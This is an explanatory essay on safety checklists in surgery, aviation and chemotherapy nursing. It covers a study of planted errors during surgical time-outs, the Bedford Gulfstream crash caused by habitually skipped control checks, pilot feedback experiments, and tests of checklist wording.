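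## The surgical time-out, and whether a pause makes people look

An operating team has no sensor to confirm that the child on the table is the one with the hernia on the left. People have to establish it by talking to each other, and the World Health Organization (WHO) built its surgical checklist around three pause points at which they do so. In the manual that accompanies the checklist, WHO (2009) sets out who takes part in each and what they say:

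| Pause point | Who takes part | What they say aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, before anaesthesia | At least a nurse and the anaesthetist | The patient's identity, operation, site and consent, which the patient confirms if possible; whether the site has a mark; whether the anaesthetic machine, drugs and oxygen monitor are ready; any allergy, airway problem or risk of heavy bleeding |
| Time-out, before the first cut | Everyone in the room | Their names and roles; the patient, operation and site; whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour; each profession's concerns about the operation; whether the scans are on display |
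| Sign-out, before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | The operation they actually performed; whether the counts of instruments, sponges and needles are complete; the labels on specimens; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

One person coordinates all three, often the circulating nurse, who is free to move around the room. At the time-out, the coordinator might name the patient, the operation and the site and ask whether everyone agrees. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse must then each say they agree.

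Some answers prompt immediate action. If nobody has given the antibiotic, for example, the team gives it before the surgeon cuts. The checklist covers expected blood loss at both the sign-in and the time-out, so an anaesthetist who has prepared for light bleeding has a second chance to learn that it may be heavy.

Other items can be answered with a set phrase. In a routine operation, WHO's manual allows the surgeon to say that the case is routine and how long it will take, and the anaesthetist to say that there are no special concerns. These replies save time, but people can give them without thinking about the patient, even though the manual warns that the goal is not "rote recitation".

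### Stopping everyone, or checking while the work goes on

Pilots usually run the taxi checklist while one of them steers. The surgical checklist similarly lets work continue at two of its three pause points, and requires everyone in the room to stop only at the time-out. The coordinator can go through the sign-in items one at a time as the anaesthetist prepares, and the team can do the sign-out while the surgeon closes the wound.

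When a surgical team stops for the time-out, nobody has to choose between listening and another task, and everyone hears the same statement at the same moment. If the surgeon says that a child has no allergies, the person who knows otherwise is in the room and free to object. When a team runs a checklist during other work, that person may be busy or out of earshot. A team doing a planned operation can also usually wait, unlike a flight crew that a controller has just cleared for take-off. If the team discovers before the first cut that the plan names the wrong side, fixing the mistake only delays the operation.

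Checking during the work has advantages too. An anaesthetist who checks the oxygen monitor while attaching it is looking straight at it, whereas one who confirms ten minutes later that it works may rely on memory. With seven people in the room, a one-minute full stop also takes up seven minutes of working time, so a designer can include only a few.

A pause frees people to check what they hear, but they may think about something else instead. To find out which they do, someone has to say something false during a time-out and see who objects.

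### 120 planted errors

*The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery* (Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2020) describes a 16-month study in which two senior surgeons in a German paediatric surgery department made deliberate errors during the time-out. The department performed 1,800 operations in that period, and the surgeons made an error in 120 of them, chosen at random. The researchers kept the share below one in ten so that nobody would become suspicious.

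A random list also determined the kind of error, and the surgeon made up the details. He might give a different but ordinary name, switch left and right, or name another operation on the same part of the body. He might invent an allergy or deny a real one, call a boy a girl, or misstate the child's age by up to 50 per cent. Parents and patients aged 14 or over had consented. Apart from the researchers, only the chief of anaesthesia and the hospital's director of operative services knew about the study.

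The surgeon began each time-out by saying "timeout" loudly, and everyone had to stop non-essential activity. He read the patient's name, date of birth, operation and side from the consent form, then covered matters such as scans, antibiotics and allergies. The anaesthesiologist and a nurse then gave their reports, and the surgeon asked whether everyone agreed. An observer, usually a senior medical student, recorded whether anyone had challenged the error by the end of the surgeon's part. If nobody had, the surgeon pretended to remember the correct fact and told the team, because the ethics board had insisted that no operation go ahead on false information.

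| What the surgeon got wrong | Errors planted | Errors challenged | Share challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Site or side | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Operation | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| All errors | 120 | 65 | 54% |

The researchers had expected the teams to catch more than 90 per cent of the errors. That was far too high, even allowing for uncertainty. With 120 errors, the range around the 54 per cent they caught is 45 to 63 per cent. Other surgeons may have been less optimistic. In a survey that Muensterer and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of paediatric surgeons regularly used a surgical checklist, but only 55 per cent thought a time-out improved safety.

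All 120 time-outs included every required element, so a manager who judged them by the completed forms would have found nothing wrong.

The teams were also no better at catching dangerous errors than fairly harmless ones. They challenged 33 of the 60 errors that could lead directly to serious harm (a wrong name, operation, side or allergy) and 32 of the 60 errors about gender and age.

Anaesthesiologists made 64 per cent of the catches, nurses 28 per cent, surgical residents or fellows 6 per cent, and medical students 1 per cent. Once the anaesthesiologist had objected, nobody else needed to, so these figures do not show how likely each person was to notice an error. But they do show how little the number of listeners helped. Five people who noticed errors independently and spoke up about them would together catch 54 per cent even if each caught only 14 per cent.

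Staff in other hospitals may challenge errors more or less often than this study found. The surgeon's correction came before the closing question about whether everyone agreed, so some people may have lost the chance to object. But the surgeons made deliberate errors in one of every 15 time-outs, probably far more often than real errors occur, which may have kept the staff unusually alert. The study also covers a single department and had no comparison group with a different kind of time-out. It measures how often these teams challenged an error, but provides only weak evidence about why they missed the rest.

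### Why nobody challenged the other 55

The pause may have been too short for people to compare what they heard with what they knew. Muensterer and colleagues neither reported its length nor varied it, so they cannot rule this out. But time alone does not explain which errors people missed. In their sample script, the surgeon gives the child's age and gender together, as in "a ten-year-old boy". Listeners therefore had practically the same time to object to either, yet they challenged 77 per cent of the wrong genders and 30 per cent of the wrong ages.

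The difference is probably that people in the room already know whether the patient is a boy or a girl. If the surgeon says a ten-year-old is eight, that sounds plausible, and a listener would have to check the record to catch the error. A longer pause would help with that error only if someone used the time to check the record.

A second explanation is that many listeners had nothing to do. The people who caught most of the errors had a part to speak. The anaesthesiologist had to report the child's weight and any recorded allergies straight after the surgeon finished, and works with such facts throughout the operation. The scrub nurse had to confirm that the instruments were ready. Students had no part. Someone who is only listening can easily stop paying attention, even when all other work has stopped. Muensterer and colleagues cite a field study in which at least one member of the operating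 team was actively distracted in more than one in ten procedures.

Not every task helps people catch errors. Residents recorded the time-out on the paper form, but residents and fellows together made only 6 per cent of the catches. A person can write down that a child has no allergies without asking whether it is true. Reporting allergies from the record is a better task because it brings in a source other than the surgeon. Even so, the teams missed half of the allergy errors. The true share is very uncertain with only 14 cases, but a relevant task didn't guarantee a catch.

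Rank could also explain the residents' silence. They depend on the senior surgeon for their training, and correcting him in front of the team may feel risky. On the 60 observed flights, first officers also corrected captains less often than captains corrected them. But residents and students also had less experience and no checking task, so their low share of the catches could reflect either fear or inattention.

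Correcting a child's age takes hardly more courage than correcting a child's gender, so fear of the surgeon cannot account for the large gap in how often teams challenged the two errors. When the surgeon named the wrong operation, teams challenged only 7 of 16 errors. Rank may matter more in these cases, since a nurse who notices may assume that the surgeon has changed the plan for a good reason.

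The lack of a checking task therefore fits the results best, though rank probably contributed for some errors. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers did not ask people why they had said nothing, and they counted those who noticed an error but kept quiet the same as those who noticed nothing. They recommend that future studies ask. A better test would have each listener mark any discrepancy on a slip of paper before anyone spoke. Marked discrepancies that nobody raised aloud would suggest that rank kept people quiet, while blank slips would suggest inattention. Researchers could then vary the length of the pause and the listeners' tasks separately.

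The form of the time-out may also have made it easy to stay silent. Muensterer and colleagues say it strictly followed WHO's format, but they describe a surgeon who made the statements and then asked whether everyone agreed. In WHO's manual, the coordinator asks the question and three people must each answer. A team working that way might catch more errors, or its members might learn to say "agreed" as automatically as pilots say "set".

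Studies of patient outcomes cannot show whether the pause makes people look. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before eight hospitals adopted the WHO checklist with 3,955 afterwards, and reported the large falls in deaths and complications that Gawande describes. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals and found much smaller changes, from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent for deaths and from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent for complications, neither statistically significant. The eight hospitals introduced the pause together with training and team briefings, and three of them also changed where patients received antibiotics. At one of the eight, teams had already been confirming the patient and site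 aloud before every operation, yet complications still fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent, so that confirmation cannot explain the improvement there. The Ontario study used hospital records, which show deaths and complications but not what a team did during its pause. Neither study included teams that used the same checklist without stopping, so neither can isolate the pause's effect.

### What a pause point needs

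A team can forget a pause as easily as a checklist item, so the pause needs a trigger that people cannot get past. The surgeon's request for the scalpel is a good one, since no operation starts without it. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a "knife check" that neurosurgeons designed after six operations or procedures involving side errors came to light in 2006. Immediately before anyone hands over the scalpel, at least two staff members confirm the details aloud, with no paper record. The neurosurgeons concluded that this would have caught every side error they knew of. They reached that conclusion in hindsight, about errors they already understood, and it holds only if both people would have checked properly.

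The German department also had a rule against handing over a scalpel before everyone had agreed, except in an emergency. This kind of rule works better than a reminder because the surgeon needs another person's cooperation to break it.

The time-out has to come before the first step that could cause harm, which is not always the first cut. In *CORESS feedback*, which publishes surgeons' reports of their own mistakes, a surgeon describes injecting local anaesthetic into the wrong side of a patient before the time-out. He had placed the mark so high that he couldn't see it when he uncovered the patient for the injection. The patient was awake but sedated and did not object, which falsely reassured him. He now places the mark where it is easy to see and delays sedation until after the time-out.

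A pause can also come too early. In an abstract listed by Stanford Health Care, Caruso, Munshey and colleagues (2018) report that teams at one children's hospital were holding the time-out before they prepared and draped the patient, when they should have held it just before the incision. People can forget what they confirmed while they do that work, and the drapes may cover the surgical site mark.

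Once the team has stopped, each person needs something to check. Muensterer and colleagues suggest that everyone, including students, should have an active part, and they doubt that telling people to pay more attention will achieve much. Their results suggest that speaking is not enough unless it involves a second source, which the team lacks if everyone only listens to the surgeon. One person could read the side of the operation from the consent form while another looks at the mark on the skin and a third reads the allergies from the record.

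Corbally (2014), in *Can We Improve Patient Safety?*, argues that parents know more than anyone about their child's condition and planned operation, but that hospitals traditionally leave them out of the time-out, perhaps to spare them stress. WHO lets a parent confirm the details at the sign-in, before the child is asleep. The parent's answers can help at the time-out only if someone remembers them or has written them down.

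The people who check must also be able to stop the operation. WHO gives this authority to the coordinator, who should not let the team continue until it has dealt with every step. In its manual, WHO acknowledges that this may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully. It also wants the heads of surgery, anaesthesia and nursing to support the checklist publicly and use it in their own operations. In the German study, the surgeon who made the false statement also led the time-out and asked for agreement, so anyone who objected had to interrupt the person in charge.

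A task and the authority to stop may reinforce each other. *Run More Effective Time Outs*, an article from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, advises giving every team member a specific role because this can lessen the fear of speaking up. This is practitioners' advice, not a measured effect, but it makes sense. A nurse whose job is to read the side from the consent form can say "the form says left" without appearing to question the surgeon's competence. If she also holds the scalpel, the surgeon cannot begin until they have found out which side is correct.

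## The Gulfstream crash at Bedford, and how crews stop running a checklist

Unlike a surgeon whose nurse can withhold the scalpel until the time-out, the two pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet had nobody to make them wait for a checklist. For at least nine months, they left out an important check before almost every flight. On the night of 31 May 2014, they tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with the controls locked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and burned, killing all seven people on board.

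A gust lock stops the wind from moving a parked aircraft's control surfaces, the hinged panels that pilots use to climb, bank and turn. On the G-IV, pilots release it by lowering a red handle next to the flap lever. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) identifies two checklist items that should have caught the mistake. The first, on the engine-start checklist, was to release the lock. The second, on the checklist for use after engine start, was a flight control check, in which a pilot moves each control as far as it will go in both directions. With the lock on, the pilot would have found that the controls did not move freely.

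The manual called for five checklists before take-off. In the about 11 minutes between the passengers' boarding and the aircraft's arrival at the runway, the voice recorder captured no mention of any of these checklists.

The crew continued despite several later signs. As they turned onto the runway, a rudder message appeared. The manual classed it as advisory, so they discussed it briefly and went on. When the captain pushed the throttles forward, they stopped at about half their usual travel, so he engaged the autothrottle, which moved them further. Between 60 and 80 knots, the control column should have moved back by itself as air flowed over the tail. This check was in the full manual but not on the abbreviated card in the cockpit. Pilots also normally put a hand on the column only at about 80 knots, too late to feel it move.

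The captain discovered the problem when he tried to raise the nose. He said seven times in 13 seconds that the lock was on. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft could have stopped on the pavement if the crew had braked and cut the power within about 11 seconds of his first remark. They began braking after 10 seconds but did not pull back the throttles until 4 seconds later.

### The crew's 175 earlier take-offs

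A memory card in the aircraft held data from the crew's previous 175 take-offs, going back to August 2013, which investigators used to see how far the pilots had moved the controls before each one. The pilots had done a complete check before two take-offs and a partial check before 16, fully moving one or two of the three sets of controls. The check was therefore incomplete or missing before 173 take-offs, or 98 per cent by the NTSB's figure. The NTSB concluded that the pilots had skipped the check habitually and on purpose.

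The NTSB could find no figures on how often other business crews did the same, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a U.S. trade body, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. The two organisations used similar but not identical definitions:

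| Flight control check | Bedford crew, 175 earlier take-offs | NBAA survey, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 82% |
| Partial | 9% | 16% |
| None | 90% | 2% |

The surveyed crews shortened or skipped the check on 17.66 per cent of flights, a rate the NBAA called "very disturbing". The 2 per cent of flights with no check at all matter more for the danger at Bedford, because a gust lock holds all three sets of controls and a pilot who fully moved any one of them would have discovered it. A partial check can still miss a fault in the controls that the pilot didn't move.

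The rates may have been higher across business aviation as a whole. The data came from operators that ran programmes to collect and analyse flight data. Only about 1 per cent of business operators had such a programme, and they probably paid more attention to safety than the rest.

The NTSB had suggested that the Bedford pilots might not be outliers. The survey supports this for incomplete checks but not for skipped ones. The NBAA published no breakdown by crew, so it is unclear whether many crews skipped the check occasionally or a few skipped it nearly always. If all the skipped checks came from crews who skipped as often as the Bedford pilots did, those crews would have made about 2.3 per cent of the flights.

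### How a check disappears

Nobody recorded how the Bedford habit began, and investigators could not ask the pilots. The NTSB drew on earlier research for a likely explanation, procedural drift, in which a crew's practice gradually moves away from the written procedure. Checklist fatigue can develop in the same way.

Crews stop running a check when the item is almost always in order. The Gulfstream's elevators, the panels on the tail that raise the nose, moved normally during all 175 earlier take-offs, so a control check would probably have found nothing wrong before any of them. The NTSB cites Degani and Wiener, who suggest that pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault may come to think it less important.

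When a pilot skips the check and nothing happens, he has saved a few seconds, and skipping it again is easier. But he can learn little about the risk from a run of safe flights. Even if the Bedford crew had been leaving the lock on once every 59 flights on average, they would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 175 flights without doing so.

Some G-IV pilots evidently forgot the lock. A contract pilot told investigators that some who had started the engines with it on would briefly cut the hydraulic pressure to the controls to release it without shutting the engines down. A crew who know that trick may see a forgotten lock as a small nuisance. One of the Bedford pilots apparently tried it at about 150 knots, when releasing the lock would have taken an estimated 189 pounds of force.

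Skipping the checklist becomes a settled habit when the other pilot stops objecting. The Bedford pilots had worked for the same owners for 12 and 27 years. They flew together for 85 per cent of the aircraft's hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier recalled that the captain made a complete control check before every flight, though without reading the checklist item by item. Either the captain's habits had since declined, or he was more careful with a colleague he did not know well. Both explanations suggest that a permanent partner is a weak safeguard against skipped checks.

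Flying with different colleagues can help even if most of them say nothing. On the 60 flights that Berman observed, someone corrected only 14 per cent of checklist deviations. At that rate, a pilot who skipped a check on 20 flights with 20 different colleagues would have a 95 per cent chance of hearing at least one objection, but he would hear none if he always flew with one colleague who had accepted the omission.

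The NTSB makes a similar point about large airlines, where pilots constantly fly with people they have just met and need a standard way of working. But in industry data it cites from more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, observers saw at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49 per cent of flights.

### Length, repetition and the number of lists

Repetition causes this kind of drift, and a shorter checklist would not necessarily prevent it. The flight control check is a killer item, so even the shortest checklist would include it, and crews would still find the controls working on almost every flight.

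Bedford and the NBAA survey are the best evidence for fatigue from repetition, because crews skipped a check that was brief and vital, but neither proves the cause. A stronger test would be to follow the same pilots over several years and see whether they skipped the check more often as they gained experience. The memory card covers only nine months, when the habit was already established, and the NBAA did not report pilots' experience.

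A crew tired by a checklist's length should behave differently. They would take shortcuts throughout the list, as some of the pilots Degani and Wiener observed did, and would do better with fewer items. The evidence for this kind of fatigue is still mostly observation and pilots' complaints.

A crew can also tire of having too many lists, even if each is short. Every list interrupts other work, and someone has to remember to start it. The G-IV has five lists before take-off, but many aircraft whose crews run their lists faithfully also have several. On the 60 observed flights, crews failed to start a list 13 times, or on about 2 per cent of occasions if every flight had ten lists. Some of those omissions were probably ordinary forgetfulness. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give similar crews the same items in two lists and in ten, which none of the studies described here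 did.

A designer who misidentifies why crews stop running a checklist can make the problem worse. Splitting a long list into several short ones may reduce fatigue from length, but it gives crews more lists to run. Merging lists has the opposite effect. Neither change gives pilots more reason to expect a locked control, because locked controls remain just as rare.

### What feedback did for student pilots

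Pilots get little feedback from routine flights on how well they complete checklists. *The Effect of Feedback on the Accuracy of Checklist Completion* (Rantz, Dickinson and colleagues, 2009) tested what happens when they do get it. Eight college students, all qualified to fly on instruments, made simulated flights on a computer-based trainer. At first they received feedback only on their flying. Later the experimenters also showed them graphs of their checklist performance and praised any improvement. Finally, the experimenters stopped the checklist feedback.

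*Using Graphic Feedback to Eliminate Checklist Segment Timing Errors* (Rantz, 2010) gives the results of that experiment and details the method of a second one. Six students with an average of 186 flying hours made 256 flights in a simulator of the Cirrus SR20, a light aircraft. They alternated between paper and digital versions of a 70-item checklist divided among eight stages of flight.

After each flight in the feedback phase, the experimenter showed the student a line graph of items completed correctly on each flight so far. A second graph divided the latest flight by stage and showed how many items the student had done correctly, done incorrectly or omitted. The experimenter did not reveal which items were wrong. Feedback ended once a student had scored at least 95 per cent on three flights in a row.

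Different students began receiving feedback at different times. If a student's score is steady and then jumps when that student's own feedback begins, practice alone is an unlikely explanation. *A feedback intervention to increase digital and paper checklist performance*, published in 2011, gives accuracy figures for paper and digital lists:

| Checklist | Correct before feedback | Correct with feedback | Correct after feedback ended |
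|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 2009 experiment | 53% | 98% | 99% |
| Paper, 2011 publication | 38% | Nearly 100% | Close to 100% |
| Digital, 2011 publication | 39% | Nearly 100% | Close to 100% |

Students also got better at starting each list on time. Before feedback, one of Rantz's six students mistimed the paper climb list on 92 per cent of flights. With feedback, that student never mistimed it. After the feedback ended, the six students made one timing error in total. When they returned 60 to 90 days later for four more flights each, they made none.

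In *Comparing the Accuracy of Performing Digital and Paper Checklists*, Rantz and Hilton (2009) found no significant difference in accuracy between digital and paper checklists under a normal workload. With only six students, they could easily have missed a small difference, but feedback raised scores by about 60 percentage points on both.

These students had not had decades to grow tired of checklists, yet at first they got about half or more of the items wrong. Years of repetition therefore can't be the only cause of poor checklist use. The students also improved without learning which items they had missed, so they must have known how to run the list, or been able to work it out from the card, but lacked a reason to do it carefully.

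Rantz told his students before the first flight that cameras would record them, but they performed poorly until he showed them a count of their checklist items. An organisation that installs a camera or a recorder should not expect it to improve checking if nobody passes the results back to the people it records.

The lasting improvement is the most encouraging result, but it has limits. The cameras kept running after the feedback ended, and by then the students knew what the experimenter was counting. Each flew alone, so no partner could encourage a shortcut. The follow-up covered a few flights two or three months later, whereas a habit like the one at Bedford may take years to form. The experiments combined graphs with praise, so they do not show whether the graphs would have worked alone.

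Several of these publications also describe the same simulator and the same number of students, so they probably draw on one experiment. If so, the evidence comes from about 14 people. The effect was large and appeared in nearly all of them, which is convincing evidence about students in a simulator. None of these experiments tested whether the habit can be restored in an experienced crew that has stopped checking.

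### Discipline, redesign or feedback

Many people in aviation saw Bedford as a failure of discipline. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, wrote in a statement attached to its report that both pilots had completed simulator training eight months before the crash. They could not have passed without running the checklists and checking the controls, so they knew what to do but didn't do it when nobody was testing them. Insurance Journal's *Corporate Pilots Often Neglect Required Safety Checks* (2016) quoted an expert who called failure to perform such checklists "one of the mortal sins of flying".

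The survey partly supports this view. Crews made a complete control check on 82 per cent of flights, so ordinary checklists did not stop pilots from checking properly. The students also reached almost perfect scores without a new list. Good checking therefore does not require a redesigned list, at least over a few months.

Yet the Bedford pilots' employer already required them to complete every checklist, and its operations manual warned that they could lose their jobs for deliberately disregarding procedures. The chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was sitting beside the captain that night. An outside auditor had praised the company in 2012 for following best practice in all parts of its operation, but had not watched a flight. The NTSB thought that watching one might not have revealed how often the pilots broke the rules.

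The survey also provides a rough test of whether warnings improve discipline. Two weeks after the crash, the NTSB published a preliminary report that revealed the missing check. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 per cent before the accident and 1.47 per cent after it, but had risen to 2.03 per cent by December 2015. The report may explain little of even the initial fall, since the rate peaked at 6.29 per cent in January 2013 and may already have been declining. The share of flights with an incomplete or missing check was 17.66 per cent up to the final report in September 2015 and 17.58 per cent in the three months after it.

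Code7700, a website for professional pilots, points out that pilots do not set out to be negligent and that the same thing could happen to any of them. This helps explain why a general appeal to pilots achieves so little. A pilot whose habits have drifted over several years may agree with it without realising that it applies to him.

A better gust lock design could have saved the Bedford crew without any change in their habits. Gulfstream had intended the lock to limit the throttles to 6 degrees of movement, too little for the aircraft to gain significant speed. Tests on nine other G-IVs found that the throttles could move 18 to 24 degrees with the lock on. Gulfstream had relied on a review of engineering drawings to show that the design met the regulations, and neither it nor the FAA had tested how the mechanism worked. The NTSB concluded that a working interlock would most likely have prevented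 the accident, and recommended modifying every G-IV.

A physical block is the best protection where designers can build one, because it works even when pilots are bored or overconfident. But it covers only the danger it was built for. An interlock on the gust lock would not reveal a jammed rudder or a control that moved the wrong way, but a control check can. The interlock can also fail unnoticed, because pilots who always release the lock never test it.

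A shorter, better-ordered list can probably slow the decline for the remaining checks. But even a well-designed check turns up nothing wrong nearly every time, and two pilots who always fly together can still tacitly agree to skip it, so they need information from outside the cockpit.

At Bedford that information was on the memory card, but the company had no programme for analysing it. Having one might not have been enough, because all the flights in the NBAA survey came from operators with such programmes, and their crews still shortened or skipped the check on more than one flight in six. The NBAA does not report whether those operators had told their crews about the omissions. Rantz's results suggest that operators should tell them, by giving each crew a count of its own checks instead of a general warning.

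How often to repeat the feedback is uncertain. The students maintained their performance for 60 to 90 days, so a count every three months would stay close to the tested interval. Longer gaps may work, but the experiments provide no evidence for them.

Feedback also depends on being able to tell whether someone made the check. A control check moves parts of the aircraft, and a recorder can measure that movement, but a glance at the flap lever leaves no trace. Designers can make feedback easier by choosing checks that produce evidence, such as moving a control or copying a reading from an instrument.

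## Experiments on how checklist items are worded

An item worded "Flight controls: checked" gets the same answer whether or not anyone has moved the controls. Designers can instead write an item that requires a reading and includes where to find it. Researchers have rarely tested how much the wording matters. In the most direct experiment, published in 2010, hospital researchers in Toronto compared two checklists for nurses giving chemotherapy.

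The nurses gave some drugs through an ambulatory infusion pump, a portable device that delivers a drug at a programmed rate. One nurse programmed the pump, and a second used a checklist to verify the settings. The procedure required the second nurse to copy the values from the pump's screen before comparing them with the drug label, so that she wouldn't know what values to expect when she read the screen.

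The researchers watched 13 nurses for 30 hours and found that the nurses did not use the list this way. Its first lines were for the total dose and the duration of the infusion, which the pump did not show, so the nurses had to start with the label or the doctor's order. By the time they looked at the pump, they knew which numbers to expect. They also did not routinely check the patient's identity, although the form had an instruction at the top to compare the label with the patient's armband.

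The first six items in the revised list followed the pump's own prompts. The identity check had its own line, which told the nurse to compare the name and medical record number on the armband with those on the label. The researchers also added a reminder of the "five rights" (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time) and a graphic that read "STOP! Knowing all you know, does this order make sense to you?"

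Ten nurses tried both lists in a laboratory with patient charts, background noise and one-way mirrors. An actor played the nurse who had programmed the pumps, and two others played patients and interrupted with unscripted conversation. Each participant checked seven pumps with each list, and half of them began with the old one. For each list, the researchers planted 130 errors of four kinds:

| Planted error | What the list told the nurse | Caught with old list | Caught with new list |
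|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | Both: copy each setting from the pump | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | Old: an instruction above the list. New: a line naming two details to compare | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Label that did not match the order | Both: check the label against the order, with no details named | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Order that was wrong for the patient | Old: nothing. New: the five rights and the "STOP!" question | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

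Only the improvement for wrong patients was statistically significant. Checks averaged 1 minute 55 seconds with the new list and 2 minutes 16 seconds with the old one. That difference could be chance, but the new list evidently did not add much time, even though nurses now had to walk to the bedside.

The researchers reported that overall detection rose from 38 to 55 per cent. According to a later correction, these figures are averages of the four rates, so each kind of error has equal weight. Counting individual errors gives a smaller gain, from 66 of 130 (51 per cent) to 76 of 130 (58 per cent). With the new list, nurses caught 13 more wrong-patient errors and 3 more mismatched labels, but 6 fewer wrong settings.

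### What the armband line changed

The researchers concluded that specific instructions work better than general reminders. The result for wrong-patient errors supports a slightly different conclusion, because the old instruction to compare the label with the armband was already fairly specific. But it stood above the list, and the old procedure left the comparison to the first nurse, after the second had handed back the pump. The new line assigned the comparison to the second nurse, placed it among the items she was working through, and named the two details to compare. The experiment tested these changes together, so any of them could explain most of the gain.

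The evidence that vague wording does harm comes mainly from comparing different kinds of error. Nurses caught 80 to 90 per cent of errors when a checklist line named the details to compare, but only 45 to 60 per cent when it told them to check the label against the order. This comparison is weaker, because some errors are harder to spot however the checklist is worded. In another Toronto simulation, reported in *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues, 2014), nurses who worked without interruption missed a wrong drug name 17 per cent of the time and a wrong volume in a pump 56 per cent of the time.

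There is still good reason to expect specific wording to help. A nurse told to check the label against the order must decide whether that means the drug, the dose, the rate, the volume or all of them. She must also, while a patient is talking to her, remember which ones she has checked. If she compares only the drug and the dose, she can honestly mark the item as complete and still miss a wrong rate. If the checklist has a separate line for each detail, she doesn't have to decide what to compare, and the blank lines show her what remains.

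Another reason the "STOP!" question failed is that nurses had no second document to check the order against and had to rely on what they knew about chemotherapy and the patient. They could also easily assume the order made sense because a doctor had written it. The researchers thought it might be unrealistic to expect people to work through a series of mechanical comparisons and then switch to clinical judgement, so they suggested separating the two tasks.

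Nurses caught none of the 30 errors with the general reminder, but it could still help them occasionally. If they caught one such error in ten, they would still miss all 30 about 4 per cent of the time, or somewhat more often if the same nurses tended to miss them all. The researchers did not test a specific item for this kind of error, such as one asking whether the dose was below the protocol's limit for the patient's weight, so we do not know whether one would have worked.

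The experiment was also too short to show whether the armband line would keep working. The nurses had used the old list for months but first saw the new one in the laboratory, where the unfamiliar line may have attracted attention. After a thousand correct armbands, they might check the armband without really looking, as pilots do with a flap lever that is always in the right place. Even when the line was new, the nurses missed one wrong patient in five.

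### Answers that state a value

Wording also determines what people say or write when they complete an item. Degani and Wiener found that many airline checklists used replies such as "set", "checked" and "completed", which do not describe the aircraft's state. They recommended that replies give the actual status or value wherever possible.

One quoted report comes from a pilot whose crew was tired and rushed late at night. The first officer normally entered a take-off speed in the autopilot before take-off, but this time the speed from the previous approach was still there. When the pilots reached the airspeed item on the checklist, they looked at the markers on their instruments, which seemed to be in their usual arrangement, and one of them answered "checked and set". They noticed the mistake only during the take-off roll.

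The pilot suggested replying with what the crew could see, such as "Altimeters 30.10". An altimeter uses air pressure to show height, so pilots must set it to the local pressure, here 30.10 inches of mercury. He pointed out that saying the number takes no longer than "checked and set".

A pilot can say "checked" after a glance at the general arrangement of the instruments, but he has to look at the digits to read out a pressure of 30.10. A colleague who knows the correct pressure can also hear if the number is wrong. Degani and Wiener add that calling out the take-off speeds helps prepare the crew for take-off. They based their advice on incident reports and this reasoning, and did not test it.

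Another report they quote shows how answering with a value can fall short. On a hot day, a crew calculated that their aircraft was heavy enough to need flaps 5 instead of the usual flaps 1. Both pilots acknowledged this, but then set their instruments for flaps 1, selected flaps 1 and confirmed flaps 1 on the take-off checklist. Halfway down the runway, one of them realised the mistake and moved the lever to 5. The checklist answer had accurately stated the flap setting, but the aircraft needed a different one that day. The item would have been more useful if it had made the crew compare the setting with their calculation.

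People can also recite a value without looking, as the first officer at Dallas apparently did. A value that is the same on most flights is a poor test of whether someone has looked. Suppose an airline uses flaps 15 on nine flights in ten. A pilot who never looks but always says "fifteen" will name the required setting 90 per cent of the time. If the air pressure could plausibly have any of 50 values, a pilot who guessed would be right 2 per cent of the time.

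A designer should therefore ask for an answer that people cannot predict and can get only from the thing they are checking. A pilot asked for the pressure, for example, may repeat the number he heard on the radio a minute earlier without reading the altimeter.

### Saying it aloud did not help nurses

Prakash and colleagues tested something close to Degani and Wiener's advice. They asked nurses to say the patient's identifying details aloud, such as the name, date of birth and record number, while comparing the drug label with the armband. The researchers planted an error in which the label and armband had similar but different names, such as Pamela Chan and Patricia Chan. Actors interrupted the nurses during the check.

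Before the change, 6 of 18 nurses missed the wrong name. In a second group, trained to speak aloud, 6 of 19 missed it. The groups were so small that the true effect could be an improvement or a worsening of around 30 percentage points, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful benefit. The nurses also spoke aloud only 74 per cent of the times they should have. Still, the result does not support the idea that saying a value is enough to make people check it.

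Prakash and colleagues suggest that people making routine comparisons are prone to act out of habit and see what they expect, and that speaking aloud still depends on the nurse's vigilance. For example, a nurse might read "Pamela Chan" from the label, glance at an armband that begins with P and ends with Chan, and say the name she has just read. The experiment did not include a harder test, in which the nurse reads the record number only from the armband while someone else compares it with the label.

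The same researchers had more success with checks that the software forced nurses to make. They redesigned the ordering screen so that nurses had to verify every detail of the drug and could see which details remained. They also gave nurses a quiet booth and a fixed order of work. Among interrupted nurses, the share who missed a wrong volume fell from 89 to 58 per cent for syringes and from 94 to 58 per cent for pumps. Both results are close to the rates of 50 and 56 per cent for nurses who worked without interruptions or the new measures. Errors in the drug's name and dose also became less common, but not significantly.

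Those changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much the forced checks contributed. The checks probably helped nurses return to the right place after an interruption. They did not make wrong numbers easy to see, since more than half of the nurses still missed the wrong volumes.

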